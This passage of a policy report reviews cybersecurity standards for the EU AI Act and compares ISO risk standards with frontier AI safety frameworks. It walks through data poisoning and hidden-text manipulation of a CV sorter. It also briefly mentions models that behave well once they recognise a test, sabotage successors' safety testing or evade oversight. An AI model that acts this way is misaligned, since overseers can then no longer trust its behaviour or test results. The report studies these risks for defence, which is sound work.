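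Keeping European and international standards close has practical advantages. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as the ISO standards on quality and information security, so a company can run one set of procedures for all of them. A provider that sells in many countries would also save money if it didn't need a separate system for Europe. Under Article 40 of the Act, standards bodies should take international standards into account, but only those consistent with the EU's values, fundamental rights and interests.

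Most of these benefits don't require ISO/IEC 42001 to be a harmonised standard. Since March 2026, companies in Europe have been able to use the same text as companies elsewhere, through national versions in countries such as Ireland, Spain and Sweden. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, recommends ISO/IEC 42001 for governing AI across an organisation and EN 18286 for the quality management duties on high-risk systems. BSI publishes both standards, so it has an interest in companies using both. Its recommendation still fits what the two standards cover, and it keeps a common international base without treating good management of a company as proof that its products are safe.

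## Cybersecurity: the ENISA, Commission and ETSI analyses

Information security standards existed long before the AI Act was proposed. The best known, ISO/IEC 27001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. Analysts of AI cybersecurity have therefore had to work out how far these standards apply to AI systems and which attacks they do not cover.

ENISA published the main comparison, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* by Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, in March 2023. They concluded that general standards can reduce many of the risks, provided companies get guidance on applying them to AI. Most of the gaps they found come from differences between machine learning and other software.

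### The scope of the ENISA study

Bezombes and colleagues focused on machine learning because it dominates current AI applications and has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. They covered only attacks on AI systems, leaving aside the use of AI by criminals or to defend networks.

ENISA's "Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation" distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of cybersecurity. The narrow, traditional sense is protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, models and processes.

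| Security goal | What it means | Example of an attack on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Outsiders can't obtain protected information | Sending a model many chosen inputs to copy it or learn about its training data |
| Integrity | Data and models stay correct | Changing the training data (poisoning), or altering an input slightly so that the model misreads it (evasion) |
| Availability | The system keeps working for its users | Sending an input that takes so long to process that the system stalls |

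The broad sense adds the features that make an AI system trustworthy, such as data quality, human oversight, robustness and transparency. These features overlap with security. A person overseeing a system may be the first to notice an attack, and the logs the Act requires probably contain sensitive data that need protection. The features can also conflict with security, since an explanation that helps a user understand the system may also help an attacker. Bezombes and colleagues mainly used the narrow sense but also considered the broad one. They feared that security committees and AI committees would write separate and inconsistent standards on the same feature.

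The study covers published and draft standards from ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the bodies whose work can become harmonised standards. Other organisations had written many more. One survey listed over 250 documents on AI, but the researchers found it almost impossible to get the texts, especially of drafts, so they could judge the documents only by their titles.

The study gives no scores. Tables in an annex mark which areas of the draft Act each document relates to, but a mark shows relevance at most. Three introductory documents have a mark for all ten areas. One of them, ISO/IEC 22989, defines AI vocabulary, which isn't enough for a company to secure a system.

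### How far general security standards apply to AI

Bezombes and colleagues mainly argued that AI is "in its essence software", so whatever applies to software can apply to AI. They singled out three general standards. ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of security controls, are relevant to all three security goals. ISO 9001, on quality management, is especially relevant to integrity and availability, because data quality checks can help protect against poisoning.

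On this view, much of the apparent gap is a lack of explanation. A security manager who already controls access to databases needs to know that the training data and the model are also assets to protect, but can apply the same principles of access control to them.

The researchers also set out where the argument breaks down:

- AI systems can include hardware, infrastructure and organisational processes, which also need specific guidance.
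- Some models are so opaque that normal methods of software quality assurance may not work well on them.
- Companies comply with ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 as organisations, whereas the right security measures depend on the particular system (the same limit as with ISO/IEC 42001).
- Research on evasion, poisoning and the measurement of robustness was still too immature to standardise fully, and published results were often not comparable.
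- Standards did not fully reflect the features of machine learning, especially in their metrics and test procedures.

The study also reports a gap in traceability, meaning a record of where data and AI components came from and what happened to them on the way. A model may combine data from many sources with open-source components, and a fault in any of them can spread. The study is inconsistent about whether standards cover traceability. According to its summary, existing standards seem not to address it, but according to its conclusions it is "covered well in various standards or drafts", including the draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and remains largely unaddressed in practice. The study's recommendation that standards reflect traceability fits the summary, which implies a need for new text. If the conclusions are right, companies instead need to use the text that already exists.

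### Data poisoning: what a general standard covers

Suppose a firm trains its CV sorter on past applications that recruiters have rated. An attacker who wants the sorter to favour any CV with a certain unusual phrase can poison the training data in several ways. The table compares three of these ways with the protections Bezombes and colleagues describe, such as limiting access, logging events, and checking the source and integrity of data.

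| Method of attack | What general controls achieve | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the database, add the phrase to 500 old CVs and raise their ratings | Access limits make this harder, and logs and integrity checks can reveal it | Little, if staff act on the warnings |
| Plant 500 false records in a dataset that the firm buys | Checks can confirm who the supplier is and that the file arrived unchanged | Records that were false before the supplier sent them |
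| Send 500 fake applications through the firm's public website, with excellent qualifications and the phrase, so that recruiters rate them highly | Almost nothing, because anyone may apply and nobody breaks in | The attack itself, once the sorter retrains on these applications |

In all three cases, a general standard also lacks a test for what the model has learned. The firm could have complete records of who accessed its database and still not know that the sorter now favours the phrase.

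Better performance metrics would only partly help users detect attacks. Bezombes and colleagues suggest that users who know a system's normal precision and recall could treat unusual values as a possible sign of attack. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the system selects. If the sorter normally selects 1,000 people, of whom 900 are suitable, its precision is 90%. If five unsuitable applicants then use the phrase, it selects 1,005 people and its precision falls to 89.6%, a change too small to prompt an investigation. The researchers acknowledge that this check works better against massive attacks than against specific ones.

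The third attack in the table depends on continuous learning, in which a system retrains on data it collects while in use. Bezombes and colleagues say such a system is easy to poison because checking data quality in real time is very hard. A high-risk system that learns this way would need continuous data validation, monitoring and risk assessment, and perhaps continuous certification. In 2023 this was possible in principle, but researchers were still working out how to do it.

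Differences in vocabulary can also create a false gap. General quality standards refer to "data manipulation", so an analyst who searched them for "data poisoning" would find nothing, even where they contain a useful control. ENISA proposed guidance explaining that poisoning is a form of data manipulation and that existing standards can partly address it. In the example, such guidance would help the firm with the first attack and perhaps the second, but the third needs new methods.

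### ENISA's recommendations and the problem of assessors

Bezombes and colleagues made eight recommendations:

1. Use one set of AI security terms, including a shared classification of attacks.
2. Write technical guidance on applying software security standards to AI, and keep track of areas where research is not ready.
3. Reflect machine learning in standards through reliable metrics, test procedures, traceability and the use of other hardware or software to limit failures.
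4. Connect cybersecurity committees with AI committees.
5. Choose security requirements by analysing each system, with sector standards where needed.
6. Fund research on defences and promote benchmarks that make results comparable.
7. Support standards on the tools and competence of those who assess AI systems.
8. Keep the AI Act consistent with other EU cybersecurity laws.

The seventh concerns the competence of assessors. The researchers found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and described the competence needed to audit, test or certify AI systems. Unqualified assessors could reach wrong conclusions and "even bias the market". For instance, if one laboratory tried three simple attacks on the CV sorter and another tried fifty, providers would have a reason to choose the first. Existing standards on trustworthiness also lacked assessment methods, and some lacked the technical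 requirements and metrics to assess against.

The eighth matters because the Act offers a second route to a presumption of conformity. A high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity duties that the certificate covers. In March 2023, however, nobody had officially requested such a scheme for AI, and it was unclear how the existing assurance levels ("basic", "substantial" and "high") would apply.

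ENISA announced a follow-up in its press release *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*. The agency was collecting data from industry, standards bodies and member states on AI security requirements, data security, risk management and conformity assessment.

### The Commission's analyses: securing the whole system

The JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), published six months after the ENISA study, concludes that the Act requires the complete AI system to be secure, and covers individual parts such as a model only indirectly. A security gap in a model is therefore not necessarily a gap in compliance with the Act, and this distinction is the report's main contribution. The provider must assess the security risks of the system's design, then combine established security practices with controls specific to AI.

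Suppose applicants hide white text on a white background in their CVs to manipulate the sorter. In tests, this works for 20 of 100 such CVs. The firm adds a converter that removes invisible text, which reduces the system's failures from 20 to 5 without making the model more robust. A standard on model robustness would not mention the converter, although it prevents most of the failures.

Under the JRC's interpretation, a missing defence for models may matter less if the provider can control the risk elsewhere in the system, but a standard with many techniques for hardening models may still leave much of the duty uncovered. ENISA had warned that unsolved research problems in poisoning and evasion might be gaps under the Act, depending on how assessment worked. Some of those gaps become manageable if assessors judge the whole system.

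But the JRC accepted that measures outside the model would sometimes be insufficient, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to comply.

The 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, applies the same approach to the requested standard. It suggests that controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which includes ISO/IEC 27001, may be most relevant to the infrastructure under an AI system. The standard needs to specifically cover data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the model or with ready-made components), evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Because new attacks keep appearing, the brief recommends that the standard require a security risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, with security objectives that providers verify through testing. These objectives should apply mainly to the system, especially where defences for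 models or datasets are imperfect.

The JRC and ENISA agree on most technical points, but they recommend different kinds of document. ENISA's second recommendation was for guidance. According to the JRC's brief, most existing work on AI-specific threats was already guidance, which can't support a presumption of conformity. A guide to data poisoning could therefore fill a technical gap but leave the legal gap open.

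### ETSI's mapping of its own work

In technical report TR 104 065, ETSI (2025) compared its catalogue and work plan with the Act. ETSI's security group listed the ETSI documents that might help with each article of the Act, then listed the articles relevant to each of the group's AI security documents.

The entry for Article 15 is surprisingly thin, given that ETSI's AI work is mainly about security. It describes metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as a topic "gaining interest" and cites one specification, which covers transparency. It omits ETSI's most relevant document, TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. A later table does link seven of that specification's 13 principles to Article 15, including those on secure design, supply chains and testing.

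The reverse mapping has the opposite problem. Of its 15 documents that ETSI had not replaced, eight have "All" in the column for applicable parts of the Act. One is a report on deepfakes, which doesn't cover how a provider should run a quality management system. Another is about hardware. ETSI explains that entry by saying that the Act sets no specific requirements for hardware, but that is a reason to mark the document as outside the Act's duties. All eight are reports, which set no requirements.

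The entry for general-purpose models only refers back to the earlier articles, which wrongly implies that the high-risk duties carry over. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses Article 15 for high-risk systems separately from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Some of these results reflect the fact that ETSI wrote the report. Its engineers compared the Act with ETSI documents, so an empty entry means only that ETSI has nothing suitable, and ISO or IEEE may have a good standard. ETSI also has an interest in showing that its work is useful. Its report describes the Act's call for clear and consistent standards as "fully met" by ETSI's own quality procedures. A 2023 chart showed ETSI strongly involved in 10 of 12 AI topics, and the report cites newer work to claim activity in all 12, but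 being active in a topic is much easier than covering a legal duty.

Such a self-assessment has advantages. ETSI knows its unpublished projects better than an outsider could, and can start new ones where it finds a gap. For example, it admits that it is still studying how functional safety methods might allow reasonable oversight of autonomous systems without a person directly involved. ETSI's published documents are also free to download, so readers can check each claimed match against the text. Copyright on ISO standards prevented such checks in the JRC's public 2021 report.

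ETSI calls the mapping indicative, warns that it may have overlooked standards, and says that following a listed specification does not guarantee compliance with the corresponding article of the Act. Apart from the report itself, ETSI's security group had started no project specifically for the Act. ETSI was not writing harmonised standards for the Act either, though its experts can attend related JTC 21 meetings and JTC 21 can cite its specifications.

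The ENISA and ETSI analyses both found metrics lacking, but they aren't fully independent. Scott Cadzow, one of ENISA's three authors, also co-wrote *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence* (Mueck, Forbes and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that ETSI's report recommends as a summary of its work. Most of the white paper's other authors came from companies such as Intel, Huawei and Ericsson. Few people know these drafts well, so some overlap is hard to avoid. The finding on metrics is still credible because it goes against ETSI's interest in presenting its catalogue as complete.

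### What standards bodies have written since

The main response is prEN 18282, JTC 21's draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. CEN submitted it for public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. Comments closed in mid-July in countries such as Germany and Lithuania. If the draft passes a formal vote, CEN plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, less than seven weeks before the Commission's request lapses.

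CEN's draft follows the final wording of Article 15(5), which is wider than the proposal ENISA had to use. The proposal covered data poisoning, adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion) and model flaws, and required measures to prevent and control attacks. The final article adds model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, as well as measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The draft has a section on each of these five threats, with all five kinds of measure. A later chapter covers testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning.

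For the firm in the example, this clearly improves on a general security standard, because the firm would have to consider testing the sorter itself as well as protecting its database. The draft also counts tampering with data that a system looks up while in use as data poisoning, which matters for a chatbot that retrieves documents before answering. It is less certain how strict the tests will be. According to the contents list, the acceptance criteria, which should help decide whether a result is good enough, take up well under a page, and threats related to generative AI take up about a page.

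If a listed technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may also use another one and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while the research is unsettled, but it depends on an assessor who can recognise a weak justification.

Vocabulary is still a weak point. The draft adds a note linking data poisoning to "data manipulation", the connection ENISA wanted explained. But the note's definition of that term comes from ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software, where it means any processing of data other than moving it, including calculating an average. A security manager can't tell from the note which existing controls work against poisoning.

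The draft has a similar problem with risk. Its general definition follows the Act, and its introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Yet a note on cybersecurity risk, based on the ISO/IEC 27000 vocabulary, refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". The note isn't binding, but a reviewer should check, as with ISO/IEC 42001, whose losses a provider counts when deciding which security risks are relevant.

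The largest remaining question is conventional security. ENISA found general standards fairly strong and AI-specific text weak. The draft focuses on AI-specific security and leaves conventional cybersecurity for the supporting infrastructure outside its scope. If an attacker steals an administrator's password and changes the sorter's settings, the attack uses no AI-specific technique, but it still alters the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability, which Article 15(5) is meant to prevent. An annex recommends that companies include AI in their information security management, but it is only informative. Unless other harmonised standards cover such attacks, following prEN 18282 would give a presumption of conformity for only part of the cybersecurity duty.

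International bodies have meanwhile produced the guidance that ENISA asked for. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), known as ISO/IEC 27090, was still at the preparatory stage when ENISA listed it, and came out on 14 October 2026. According to ISO's abstract, reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it gives guidance on understanding, detecting and reducing AI-specific threats, including data poisoning and model theft, throughout a system's life. JTC 21 adapted its definition of data poisoning from a draft of this standard. However, because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it does not close the legal gap.

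In January, ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008, a specification for automated, continuous checks on systems that change through updates or retraining. This addresses ENISA's concern about continuous learning, since a certificate issued before a model is retrained is weak evidence about the retrained model. CEN's 2024 technical report on AI conformity assessment, CEN/CLC/TR 17894, examines what assessors may have to assess, from data and systems to organisations and people, and how AI changes the usual procedures. Because it is a technical report, it is a step towards ENISA's seventh recommendation but does not fulfil it.

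## Comparing ISO risk standards with the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares existing risk management standards with frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. It uses existing standards because there were no requested standards for general-purpose models to check against. The memo looks for practices that the standards lack and for basic risk management steps that the companies leave out. Its comparison follows the risk management process and is qualitative, with no scores.

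### The documents compared, and their newer versions

The five frameworks came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ziosi and colleagues picked them because they were among the oldest and most established, and not as a judgement of quality. On the other side they used mainly four documents, which don't all define risk in the same way:

- ISO 31000, on risk management in any organisation
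- ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI
- ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how to deal with safety in standards
- ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices.

The comparison does not focus on ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system. This choice kept the comparison manageable but affects one of the governance findings below.

Company frameworks change much more often than standards. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while ISO reviews a standard every five years. The memo was already slightly out of date when it appeared on 9 October 2025. It cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) had announced the third version 17 days earlier.

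Three of the five companies have published new versions since the memo:

- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from April
- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, from July.

The memo uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The information about Microsoft below comes from its 2025 framework.

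### Governance

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management ultimately responsible for risk, and make separate oversight bodies responsible for checking how management handles it. Both documents, which are only guidance, also stress that the organisation should provide enough resources and keep improving its process.

The companies' 2025 frameworks usually specified who makes decisions. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision on some safeguards, and OpenAI gave a board committee an oversight role. But Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks described resources vaguely or not at all. They also found little guidance anywhere on how to divide responsibilities in companies such as Google and Microsoft, where frontier AI is one business among many.

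Anthropic's policy was an exception on resources because it already required the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", and it still does. Meta's 2026 framework requires its Chief AI Officer to give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work. Neither company states an amount. Google DeepMind writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels, but its governance section names no officer or committee, so an outsider can't tell whether the people who manage risks are different from those who oversee that work.

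That separation matters most when an employee reports a breach of the framework. The procedure Meta is developing will send all such reports to an internal governance team and to the two officers who run the risk process. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what the standards recommend. It lets staff choose among recipients, at least one of whom is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line. If the report is about that officer, it must also go to a board member.

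Ziosi and colleagues also found that some company frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address, and that risk management standards rarely include outside testing of the product. They didn't include ISO/IEC 42001, whose annex has controls on reporting concerns and communicating incidents, so the gap in incident reporting applies to the documents they compared and not to ISO's work as a whole.

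### Capability thresholds and risk criteria

Organisations use risk criteria to judge whether a risk is acceptable. When they set these criteria, ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that they decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep measurements consistent, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Once a model has a certain dangerous capability, or comes close to it, the company must apply certain safeguards.

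Aviation has a criterion of the kind the standards describe. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, accumulates 36.5 million hours a year, so at the limit it would have one such failure about every 27 years.

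Some nuclear regulators also set numerical risk limits. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* reports that US operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year of operation.

No company framework has an equivalent figure. A recent case is Astra, which in September 2026 became the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The table paraphrases how OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this threshold and sets it beside other thresholds.

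| Threshold | What must not happen, or what triggers safeguards | Probability or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Less than 1 per billion flight hours |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | Less than 1 per 10,000 reactor-years |
| OpenAI, critical cyber capability | With suitable tools and access, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | None |
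| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | The model helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta, "high" risk | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to a catastrophic outcome | None |

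Google DeepMind's wording is closest to that of the standards, because "expected harm" normally means probability multiplied by severity. But the company doesn't say how much expected harm is too much.

Some of the newer thresholds contain numbers, but they measure capability. Meta, for example, describes a scenario in which AI finds and exploits software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI doubles the pace of progress. If the effective scale of models typically improves ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in one year. Readers can check such figures against evidence but can't use them to work out how likely a catastrophe is.

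Capability thresholds leave out how many groups try to misuse a model, which also affects the risk. Suppose 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. On average, one attack succeeds every 100 years. If a new model raises each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, one attack succeeds every 10 years. If only 10 groups try, the same model raises the frequency from one attack in 1,000 years to one in 100. The risk is then a tenth as high, even though the model has the same capability and would cross the same threshold.

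A company still has good reasons to prefer the capability threshold. It can test what a model does before release, but it may not know whether 10 groups or 100 would attempt an attack, and there is no long record of accidents to learn from. Even capability can be hard to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

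Not all mature industries rely on numbers, either. The British nuclear regulator mainly asks operators to show that they have reduced risk as far as is feasible, and judges each facility individually. Ziosi and colleagues accordingly accept either qualitative or quantitative thresholds, but want companies to justify their choice, explain how they dealt with uncertainty, and connect each threshold to severity and likelihood.

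They named Anthropic as one of the companies most explicit about justification. It had modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Version 3 of its framework no longer builds its recommendations around those levels. Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a given harm is unlikely, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This resembles the British approach, but without the regulator. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

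The memo's finding about comparability also still applies. Without a shared measure of severity and likelihood, nobody outside a company can confirm that a model it calls "critical" for cyberattacks is as dangerous as one it calls "critical" for biological weapons.

### Why intended use fits general-purpose models badly

The probabilities are missing partly because of how these models are used. Risk management standards usually start with a system's intended purpose and the setting in which people will use it. A firm that sells a CV sorter can say who will use it, on whom, and roughly how many applications it will process, so it can estimate how many people an error would affect.

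A general-purpose model has no specific intended use. The same model may sort CVs, explain chemistry to a student and write software. If its developer defines the intended use as "answering questions and completing tasks", the definition excludes almost nothing and doesn't help the risk assessor. A narrow definition would be easier to assess, but it would leave out many of the things people will do with the model. There is also no good counterpart to the flight hour as a unit for measuring risk, since an hour spent translating recipes and an hour spent planning a cyberattack carry very different risks.

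Capability thresholds avoid this problem because a developer can test whether a model could help with an attack without knowing who will use it. The frameworks' gap on likelihood is therefore connected to a gap in the standards, which offer little help when a model's use is open-ended.

Ziosi and colleagues suggest three ways to recover some context about how a model is used. A developer knows how its own staff use the model, so it can assess internal use much as the standards advise. It can learn about outside uses through contracts with the companies that build on the model. It can also monitor use after release.

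The 2026 frameworks are most specific about internal use. Anthropic assesses whether models with extensive access inside AI companies could sabotage the training or safety testing of their successors. Google DeepMind requires a review before "high-risk internal deployments" of models that reach its thresholds for AI research or for evading oversight. Both describe the setting specifically enough for an assessor to ask which systems the model can reach and who would notice if it misbehaved.

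Meta now records each frontier model's intended uses and planned form of release, which can range from internal use only to open release, where anyone can download the model. This provides the scope and context requested in the memo, at least formally. For an open release, though, the record is a weak guide to how the model will be used, because people who have the model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards and use it for other purposes.

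### Identifying risks

Under the ISO standards, organisations search for their own risks. Instead of listing risks, ISO 31000 covers the sources of risk, possible events and outcomes, effects on different groups, and the limits of what the organisation knows. The company frameworks start from a list of risks, typically including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and concentrate on assessing those.

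A team that followed only ISO 31000 could search thoroughly for risks and still overlook the possibility that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Companies' lists include such risks, but a team that relied on a list alone might miss a new kind of risk that a broader search could find.

The criteria for getting onto the list also exclude some risks. In 2025 OpenAI considered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's criteria were similar but didn't include measurability. Requiring risks to be measurable helps a company concentrate on those it can test for, but it can exclude severe risks that nobody has found a way to measure. Meta now partly deals with this by keeping a separate group of possible catastrophic outcomes that need more research before they can qualify. It also acknowledges that some serious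 harms develop gradually and leaves those to other company processes.

Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks tended not to mention the limits of the companies' knowledge, but that is no longer true of all of them. Meta warns of "unknown unknowns" and of wide disagreement among experts. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations, such as the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Google DeepMind has added a step called risk identification, which draws on internal lists of risks and outside research, and plans to add any new areas of risk it finds.

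The memo also criticised how companies describe their methods. Companies often cite red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as a way to discover risks, which calls for testers who explore widely. But they also use it to check whether safeguards work, which calls for testers who attack a known defence. A company that reports only that it "carried out red-teaming" hasn't shown that it did both. The standards include other techniques, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Researchers have done little to find out how well these techniques work for frontier AI.

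### From test results to a level of risk

ISO defines risk analysis as understanding a risk and determining its level. The standards recommend combining several techniques and checking how well existing safeguards work. AI companies rely mainly on model evaluations, which test what a model can do.

The companies' testing is more efficient than any described in the general standards. In 2025 Anthropic and Microsoft both began with a quick check and assessed a model more deeply only if the first results were worrying. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but doesn't mention such early indicators. Google DeepMind also tests models with the tools and software that outsiders are likely to add, because a model tested alone may seem weaker than the systems people will build with it.

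The frameworks' main gap is in how companies get from test results to an estimate of risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explained this step, or how they combined the results of several methods. Suppose a model's score on questions about laboratory problems rises from 40% to 60%. In the invented case of the 100 groups, the added risk depends on how often the model's help turns a failed attempt into a successful one. The higher score may change very little if most groups fail because they can't obtain materials, but it may change a lot if they fail because of laboratory errors.

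Anthropic has since tried to make the connection explicit. In its August 2026 report, it supports an overall assessment of the risk with claims about likelihood, for example that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". This is a clear improvement on a test score alone because readers can dispute particular claims, though they can't compare "very unlikely" with a limit like the one in aviation. Meta now promises to publish the reasons and test results behind each risk rating.

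Companies also save work by comparing a new model with similar ones. ISO 14971 allows medical device manufacturers to use the risk analysis of a similar device, but only if they systematically assess how the differences could affect hazardous situations. Meta groups each frontier model with comparable ones, and Anthropic's 2025 policy called for checking whether a model was notably more capable than earlier ones. Two models with the same overall score can still differ in a skill that matters for an attack, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether either company examined differences as carefully as ISO 14971 requires.

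### Deciding what to do about a risk

The next step in the standards is "risk evaluation", which means comparing the level of risk with the risk criteria. It differs from a "model evaluation" in AI, which is a test. Guide 51 recommends evaluating the risk twice, before and after safeguards, so that choosing the safeguards and deciding whether to release the product are separate decisions. Evaluating the risk twice was uncommon in the frameworks in 2025, although Microsoft did it.

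Google DeepMind has now largely closed this gap. It assesses a model's inherent risk, applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and then decides whether that risk is acceptable. This order closely follows the ISO process. Meta also assesses models before and after applying safeguards.

Meta has also changed its default response to the upper levels of risk from stopping to continuing under conditions. Its 2025 framework linked three levels of risk to "stop development", "do not release" and "release", which Ziosi and colleagues cited as an example of clear consequences. The new version replaces these labels with "develop with mitigations", "deploy with mitigations" and "deploy". The conditions are strict, and Meta may release a high-risk model, for instance, only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

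The companies' frameworks give more useful technical detail on risk treatment. They describe filters that block dangerous requests, training that makes a model refuse them, and gradual release that gives others time to prepare. Such measures seldom appear in AI risk standards like ISO/IEC 23894. The standards are stronger on procedure. They call for a reason for each measure, a plan for carrying it out, a check that it works, and further measures if the remaining risk is too high. Guide 51 also ranks the options, with safe design first, protective devices second and warnings to users last. Most of the 2025 frameworks listed possible safeguards without explaining how the company would put them in place, though OpenAI set out a plan for choosing safeguards and judging whether they were sufficient.

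Whether a company judges the remaining risk acceptable also depends on what it compares that risk with. Several companies use marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. In the example of the 100 groups, the new model adds 0.09 successful attacks a year compared with a world without AI. If a competitor already offers an equally helpful model, releasing a second one may add almost no risk.

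Google DeepMind uses both baselines. It defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but it may consider what other public models can do when it judges residual risk. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still count as acceptable because a rival's model is just as dangerous. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even if the releases together raised the rate of attacks from one every 100 years to one every 10.

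Anthropic is more open about this. It promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, as Ziosi and colleagues had recommended companies do.

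Anthropic's policy lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs alongside those it plans to adopt itself. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide safeguards on its own, because less careful developers could overtake it. ISO 31000 helps an organisation manage its own risks, but it has no step for a risk whose size depends on what competitors do.

### Published policies and actual conduct

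Because Ziosi and colleagues compared documents, many of the gaps they found may be gaps in what companies disclose. They acknowledge several times that companies may do things internally that their frameworks omit. If a framework doesn't explain how test results become a risk rating, that is evidence that the public can't check the rating, but much weaker evidence that the company has no method.

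A company can also promise something and not do it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as trying several times and keeping the best answer, so they could have made the model look less capable than it was. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, although a comparison of texts would have recorded that margin as covered. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

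The ISO standards are only part of the reason that the high-stakes industries using them are safe. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standards as validated by decades of use in those industries, but government oversight also contributed. Behrens and Özcan explain that government agencies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries commonly set the acceptable level of risk, require companies to prove that they meet it, and inspect them repeatedly. Adopting ISO 31000 word for word would not by itself subject an AI company to this oversight.

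The choice of documents also limits the findings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies, more than twice as many as the memo covers. A company may also make relevant commitments outside its main framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document describing how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. An analyst who read only the Preparedness Framework could report a gap that the newer document fills.

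Publishing more information helps, but a company's own account is still not independent evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the new risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it followed its main procedures, but that check doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

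## Adapting NIST and ISO guidance to catastrophic risks

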